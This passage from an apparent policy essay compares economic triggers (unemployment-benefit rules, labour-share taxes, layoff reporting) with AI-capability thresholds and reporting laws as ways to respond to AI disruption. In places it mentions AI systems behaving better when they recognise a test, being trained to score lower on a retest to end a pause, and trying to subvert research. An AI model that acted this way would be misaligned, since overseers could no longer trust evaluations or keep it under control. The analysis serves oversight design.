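The trigger switched the extra weeks of benefits off too early. Since 1980 the insured rate has left out people on extended benefits, so it falls when the unemployed use up their regular weeks, even if none of them finds a job. Minnesota's extra weeks ended on 19 December 2020, when the official insured rate was 4.80%. Bell and colleagues calculate that it would have been 7.41%, and rising, if it had counted everyone on benefits. Just over 25,000 people in the state were receiving the extra weeks when they stopped. The same flaw ended the programme early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had used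 it.

The comparison with earlier years can also end benefits while unemployment is still high. In May 2012, California's extra weeks of unemployment benefits ended with unemployment at 10.9%, because the rate was no longer high enough relative to previous years. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* had already found that such comparisons, and which unemployment rate is used, make a large difference to who gets help.

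A slow loss of jobs to AI would run into the same rule. If the insured rate rises steadily by g points a year and has reached x, its average over the past two years was x − 1.5g. The comparison then requires

x ≥ 1.2 × (x − 1.5g), which means x ≤ 9g

For the default trigger to switch on at the 5% threshold, the rate must be rising by at least 0.56 points a year. If it rises by half a point a year, it takes almost eight years to go from 1.2% to 5%, and the trigger still doesn't switch on. The optional trigger based on total unemployment needs a rise of only about 0.3 points a year.

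Even rapid job losses could fail to activate the default trigger. In the earlier example of nearly eight million jobs lost in a year, if everyone claimed benefits until they found work, claimants would increase by about 3.9 million, or roughly 2.6% of covered workers. That would raise the insured unemployment rate from 1.2% to about 3.8%. Total unemployment would rise from, say, 4.3% to 6.6%, just passing the optional 6.5% threshold around month 8. About half the states had adopted that option as of early 2021.

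### Proposals to tie AI policy to the labour market

In 2026 the two best-known AI companies both proposed support that expands with disruption. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Policy Framework, would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain staff |
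| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits with an automatic trigger that is the same in every state, support for people who have used up their benefits, rules that slow the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, public funds that own stakes in AI |

This is closer to a plan than to a trigger, because the thresholds are approximate and there is no rule for which month's figure would count. The time between tiers could also vary widely. US unemployment took 22 months to climb from 5% to 10% in the Great Recession, but in 2020 it went from 3.5% to 14.7% in two months. Anthropic says that many state benefit systems were overwhelmed by pandemic claims and took months to carry out emergency extensions, so even an automatic rule would depend on working computer systems.

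The investment accounts need more time than the other measures because the money in them has to grow. They would have to start before disruption is visible, so Anthropic puts them in the first tier and doesn't rely on the trigger to start them.

A 10% unemployment rate also doesn't show whether job losses are temporary or permanent. Marinescu (2025) argues in *Resilient by Design* that after a short shock, support should insure people against lost income and help them move to other industries. If jobs become permanently scarce, the usual worry that generous benefits discourage work matters less. Extended Benefits compares unemployment with earlier years, which suits a short shock but would cut people off if jobs stayed scarce.

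On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas that its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes as "intentionally early and exploratory". They include safety nets that would expand automatically when disruption from AI passes pre-set thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists cash, training and wage insurance as the kinds of support.

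A threshold for disruption "from AI" requires someone to decide which job losses AI caused. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to the part of OpenAI's plan that ties help to displacement in particular industries. It compares this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, which kept many people out through strict eligibility rules. A trigger based on total unemployment avoids the need to identify the cause of job losses, but it would also switch on in an ordinary recession. That is not much of a problem for income support, since people need the money however they lost their jobs.

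Both companies discuss moving taxes from labour towards capital, because labour is taxed more heavily and its share of income is falling. If governments took 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, each percentage point of GDP that moved from workers to owners would cost them 0.15% of GDP in revenue, or about $48 billion a year in the US. Neither company has said how far labour's share would have to fall before a new tax started. Anthropic says it is not ready to advocate any of the taxes it lists, which include levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing power or revenue.

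A labour-share trigger could fire on figures that are later revised. Suppose a tax started whenever BLS put labour's share below 53%. The record low published in September 2026 would have started it, and the later revision would have shown that the government was collecting a tax whose condition had never been met. A rule that waited for a two-year average would avoid this but delay the tax by two years.

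Layoff reporting would directly address whether AI is causing job losses. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related job losses to the Labor Department every quarter. Since March 2025, New York's labour department has asked employers who announce mass layoffs whether AI or automation was a reason. The answers may be unreliable, because a company may blame AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it to protect its reputation. Like jobless claims, the notices would also miss firms that stop hiring.

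Most of these triggers are still only proposals. Brookings (2026) wrote in June that public anxiety and election-year competition had produced a flurry of proposals, "yielding a soup, not a plan", with states starting to take the lead. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only if AI caused disruption severe enough to scramble US political coalitions. If so, Congress would legislate only after the harm, losing the time a trigger is supposed to save.

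### Capability thresholds for AI research

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that, once reached, calls for a set response. The leading companies have written such thresholds for automated AI research into their own safety rules:

| Rules | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025, lower | AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work |
| Anthropic, March 2025, upper | AI can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
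| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
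| Google DeepMind, September 2025, lower | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, upper | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

The March 2025 wording comes from the notes on the AI for Less Suffering website. "Effective scaling" covers both larger training runs and better algorithms.

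Some of these thresholds describe an ability, which a company can test before it puts the system to work, while others describe a speed-up that has already happened and so can be met very late. In the earlier calculation by Chan and colleagues, AI progress reaches ten times its starting pace 17 months after full automation of AI research. On the same assumptions, it reaches twice the starting pace after about nine and a half months and five times after about 15. If a company had to confirm the fivefold pace for three more months, it would reach its "Critical" threshold after progress had sped up tenfold. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, could be met much earlier.

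Anthropic also acknowledged that readers could take its February phrase to mean either that the pace of AI progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive, and version 3.1 of its policy defines it more clearly. If doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by only 41%, as in the earlier example, researchers would need to be four times as productive, rather than twice, to double the pace.

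The doubling test would be hard to apply even with access to company data. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's benchmarks, just short of a doubling, but the top of the confidence interval is well above twofold. METR also compared the new pace with Anthropic's own recent past, while Anthropic's wording refers to 2018–2024. If progress had already sped up by late 2025, Anthropic may have passed the threshold.

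The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards for that threshold were in place and a follow-up assessment had found them sufficient. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, saying that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The new version relies on a published safety roadmap and risk reports, some of which outside experts would review. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

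That condition weakens the trigger when the race is close. If two companies cross the threshold at about the same time, neither has a significant lead, so neither would pause if both followed this rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* still argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to maintain commitments a company won't follow. It leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, which depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. OpenAI has since called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, arguing that technical work inside individual companies won't be enough.

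### Reporting laws

Governments can't act on a threshold if only the company knows that its systems have crossed it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

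According to GovAI, the two state laws and the EU rules drew on the companies' voluntary frameworks. But neither state law sets a level of automated research at which a company must act differently. This is part of the gap that Chan and colleagues identify, since a summary of catastrophic risk can be accurate without including how much research AI does.

In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger federal rules in its Advanced AI Framework. Developers would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any substantially riskier models they use only internally, and an independent evaluator would see the unredacted version. A government agency could gain the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. But if "deployment"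 means release to customers, blocking it wouldn't stop a company from using the model for its own research.

Six months is also a long gap between reports. If progress doubled nine and a half months into a 17-month takeoff and the next report came out at month 15, a two-month response would finish just as progress reached ten times its starting pace. With monthly reports, the same response could finish by about month 12 or 13. A four-month takeoff could begin and end between two six-monthly reports. Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent if AI progress accelerates.

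Chan and colleagues want companies to report to governments and outside auditors on whether an intelligence explosion is likely, whether one has started, and whether people are still in control. The likelihood depends on bottlenecks, so companies would report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. To show whether an explosion has started, they would report the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of algorithmic progress. To show whether people are still in control, they would report how they supervise internal systems and what incidents occur.

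Their other proposals concern what governments should be ready to do:

- put independent inspectors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants
- limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or make continued development depend on safety measures
- prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres
- develop tools to verify international agreements on the pace of AI, and run war games to rehearse a crisis
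- write emergency plans for job losses, international conflict and loss of control

They warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours. Writing the trigger in advance reduces that danger, because officials would have less freedom to decide who crosses it.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators for such reporting, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, operational records and company accounts. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and consider starting with four indicators: how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of computing power between activities, and capital's share of research spending.

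Capital's share is an economic statistic for a single company. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on computing power and $2 billion on staff, making capital's share 75%. If it replaces half its staff with AI that costs $1 billion to run, the share rises to 87.5%. But the share would also reach 87.5% if the company kept all its staff and spent another $8 billion on chips to train a larger model. How the company divides its computing power would help to tell the two cases apart, because automation shifts more of it to running AI systems inside the company. The paper recommends reading the indicators together for this kind of reason.

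Tests of AI ability are the cheapest indicators, but companies may publish only good results, and new systems soon reach the top score. Systems that recognise a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use. A list of what AI systems may do without human approval is harder to manipulate. If the list grows from running small experiments to starting large training runs, outsiders learn something that benchmark scores don't show.

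### Comparing the two kinds of trigger

| | Economic triggers | Capability triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Too late for a takeoff of a year or less, unless growth or unemployment had already changed | Possibly before research is fully automated, but late if the rule waits for a measured speed-up |
| Measurability | Official series with public methods, subject to revision | Disputed baselines, tests that wear out, and data that the companies hold |
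| Openness to manipulation | Low for national totals, high for employers' explanations of layoffs | High, because companies mostly test their own systems and write their own thresholds |
| False alarms | Recessions, pandemics, changes in how people claim benefits | High test scores that don't speed up real research |
| Public legitimacy | High, because voters know what unemployment is | Lower, because few people can check the result |
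| Harm addressed | Lost income, shrinking tax revenue | Loss of control, misuse, concentration of power |

The best argument for economic triggers is that they respond to harm people can see and don't require anyone to trust an AI company. They may also be easier to agree on in advance. A legislator who thinks AI will destroy few jobs can vote for support that starts at 10% unemployment, expecting it will never cost anything. This argument is weaker for a legislator who expects an ordinary recession to trigger the support.

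Capability triggers can take effect before the economy changes, which may be the only useful time in a fast takeoff. They also address the cause, whereas paying benefits for longer does nothing about an AI that escapes its developer's control. Their main weakness is that companies can change the thresholds as they approach them. Anthropic has used three wordings for its research threshold since March 2025. Clearer language is an improvement, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a new wording clarifies the threshold or weakens it. A law could set a fixed wording and assign the measurement to someone outside the companies.

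A government that used both triggers would have to decide whether one signal is enough to act on. The numbers in the table are invented, and its economic row comes from the earlier Bayes' rule example. The table assumes that the capability trigger detects either kind of takeoff 80% of the time, gives a false alarm 20% of the time, and errs independently of the economic trigger.

| Rule | Acts in a gradual takeoff | Acts in a fast takeoff | Acts when neither is coming |
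|---|---|---|---|
| Economic signal alone | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Capability signal alone | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Either signal | 94% | 82% | 24% |
| Both signals | 56% | 8% | 1% |

Requiring both an economic signal and a capability signal almost eliminates false alarms, but it also almost eliminates any chance of acting in a fast takeoff. Measures against loss of control therefore can't wait for economic data to confirm the danger, and they need another way to limit the harm from false alarms. Cheap, reversible steps could follow a capability signal automatically. A company that crossed a threshold might have to report monthly instead of every six months, let in an outside evaluator and keep its research systems off the internet. Halting a training run is much more expensive, so a law might require an independent check first, with a deadline of a few weeks. Income support can be tied to labour-market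 data without any finding about AI.

Both kinds of trigger also need a rule for switching off. Minnesota's extra weeks ended because the indicator no longer included the people who still needed them, and a capability trigger could fail in a similar way. If a pause ended as soon as a model scored below the threshold on a repeat test, a company could end it by training the model to do worse on that test. A rule requiring the safeguards to pass an outside inspection would be harder to satisfy that way, but the inspection would need a deadline, or the regulator could extend the pause indefinitely.
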